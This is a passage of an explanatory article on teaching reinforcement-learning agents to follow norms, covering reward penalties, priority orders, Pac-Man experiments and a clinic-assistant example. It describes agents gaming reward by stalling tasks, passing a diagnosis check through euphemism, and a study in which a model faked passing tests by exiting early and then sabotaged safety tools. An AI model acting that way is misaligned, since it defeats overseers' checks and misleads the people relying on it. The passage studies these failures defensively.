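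The agent learns to predict both its future score and its future punishment. It then chooses moves either by a weighted sum of the two predictions or by picking the highest predicted score among the moves with the least expected punishment. Multiplying every punishment by the same amount, such as ten, doesn't change which policies count as most compliant, because the policies stay in the same order.

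Neufeld tested the method on a small maze with one ghost, using 1,000 games per agent:

| Trained on | Supervisor during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Score and verdicts | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Score and verdicts | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation, but the agent lost more than half its games because it had never learned to plan around the ban. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car whose route crosses a private road. The supervisor can turn the car back at the entrance, but a car that had learned the ban would have taken another route. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) adds a worse case. If a one-way street leads to the private road, the car must break one rule or the other once it gets there.

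Training on verdicts helps an agent avoid such traps, and the supervisor catches mistakes that remain after training. In the larger maze with two ghosts, an agent with only the supervisor ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent with only the training ate 34, and an agent with both ate 21.

But the punishment is the same whether a move breaks one norm or several, so it can fail to enforce duties that apply only after a breach. Neufeld's 2024 paper shows this in a game where a merchant carries wood and ore to market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it there, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. The map forces it through one such area. After training, the merchant fought the bandits. It was already breaking a norm by being there, so fighting and negotiating brought the same punishment, and fighting let it keep its goods.

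Neufeld solved this by counting violations and using the count to break ties. Fighting breaks two norms and negotiating breaks one, so the merchant negotiated. On another map, the merchant deliberately entered a dangerous area it could have avoided, because the way around led through two other dangerous areas. Minimizing the number of violations seems reasonable for trespassing, but a clinic would hardly want its assistant to betray one patient's confidence to prevent two later betrayals.

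### Why rewarding compliance leads to delay

A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls robots in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal-logic formulas with a reward attached to each. An automaton for each formula tracks the run, and the agent receives the reward whenever the formula is satisfied. A formula that describes compliance can therefore reward the agent when the rule has not required it to do anything. For example, the clinic's assistant satisfies "if you send a record to the wrong person, tell the patient" at every step where it has made no such mistake.

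Suppose the assistant earns 10 points for finishing a task and 1 point for each compliant step. Compare a quick run with a slow one:

5 steps: 10 + 5 = 15

50 steps: 10 + 50 = 60

The assistant therefore learns to drag out the task. Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and a third colleague pointed out this problem in 2024 and proposed normative restraining bolts, which punish violations instead. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use this reward:

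R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Σ rᵢ

R is the ordinary task reward, and rᵢ is the penalty for norm i. The sum covers only the norms whose automata detect a violation at this step. Without violations, the assistant now earns 10 points whether it takes 5 steps or 50.

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined these penalties with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the best moves instead of looking them up in a table. They also gave Pac-Man a "hungry" norm, which requires it to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. This conflicts with the vegan norm and takes priority over it, so Pac-Man should ideally eat exactly one ghost. The table shows averages for 20 agents trained with a method called PPO, each tested on 10,000 games:

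| Norms in training | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that broke the hungry norm | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 72.7% | 85.2% |
| Vegan | 0.005 | Not applicable | 89.2% |
| Hungry | Not reported | 5.6% | 83.2% |
| Hungry and vegan | 1.03 | 3.6% | 81.7% |
| Hungry and vegan, and stop for one move after eating a ghost | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90.0% |

Without a supervisor, the vegan agents ate about five ghosts in 1,000 games, fewer than the earlier supervised agents ate in a larger maze. The agents with conflicting norms came close to the ideal of one ghost per game. But the results depend heavily on the learning method. With DQN, another common method, agents trained on the hungry and vegan norms broke the hungry norm in 41 percent of games and won only 18 percent. Agents that learned from screen images handled the simple norms but failed when norms conflicted, partly because the penalty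 for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed opportunity.

Even the best of these agents has learned only a tendency, so a clinic would still need a monitor for its most important rules.

### When one norm always comes first

Under a strict priority order, the agent minimizes violations of the top norm and considers the next norm only to break ties. This works well when a program compares definite outcomes, as in Plato's dilemma, because many options don't violate the top norm at all and therefore tie. It works badly with probabilities because two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the agent rarely considers the lower norms.

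Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. If the chance of a collision is zero in the garage and one in a million on the road, the car stays in the garage. Neither the task nor any lower norm can change this, not even a duty to take an injured passenger to hospital. Similarly, in Neufeld's 2022 experiments, with strict priority in the larger maze, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost.

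The 2026 paper therefore searches for penalties that produce a good compromise. It trains agents with different penalties and rates them with this formula:

rating = average score / highest possible score + Σ b^w(i) · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoids, and w(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. If b is 10 and two norms have ranks 2 and 1, one percentage point of compliance with the more important norm counts as much as ten points with the other. The larger b is, the closer the rating comes to a strict order of priority.

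When the researchers raised b for Pac-Man's hungry norm and a norm against eating orange ghosts, compliance with the hungry norm improved slightly, but violations of the orange-ghost norm increased much more. A moderate b seems better here, but someone has to choose it. For a clinic, that means deciding how many delayed emergency messages would be as bad as one leaked record.

The search also takes a lot of computation, even for a small arcade game. It trained 500 agents for each set of norms, and each agent took up to about five hours on a single processor core, so one set of norms could need around 2,500 hours of processor time.

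### Passing the check without serving its purpose

Training on verdicts tends to reinforce any behavior that passes the check and helps with the task, even if it doesn't serve the rule's purpose. Suppose the clinic penalizes its assistant for revealing diagnoses to employers, but the program that labels messages detects only the names of illnesses. The assistant could learn to write "he takes the usual antiretroviral drugs" instead of "he has HIV", without any intention to deceive, because the first wording wouldn't be penalized. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler assume that the labels are correct and warn that faulty ones would lead to missed or undeserved punishments.

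Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* provides evidence of the general risk. Researchers gave an experimental model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks. It learned to make tests appear to pass without solving the tasks, for example by ending the test program early with a code that signals success. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The checks were coding tests rather than ethical rules, and the researchers had made cheating easier to learn. The study shows that the problem can occur and spread to other behavior, but gives little evidence of how often training on a symbolic monitor's verdicts would cause it.

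A clinic could look for this problem by testing its assistant with a second check not used in training. If the assistant passes the first check more often but does no better on the second, it has probably learned to satisfy the first check without serving its purpose. When Feng and colleagues trained a model with VeriCoT, its reasoning passed more often but its answers were no more accurate, which is a mild version of this result. For the rule on diagnoses, a pharmacist could do the second check by reading a sample of the assistant's messages and trying to guess what each patient has.
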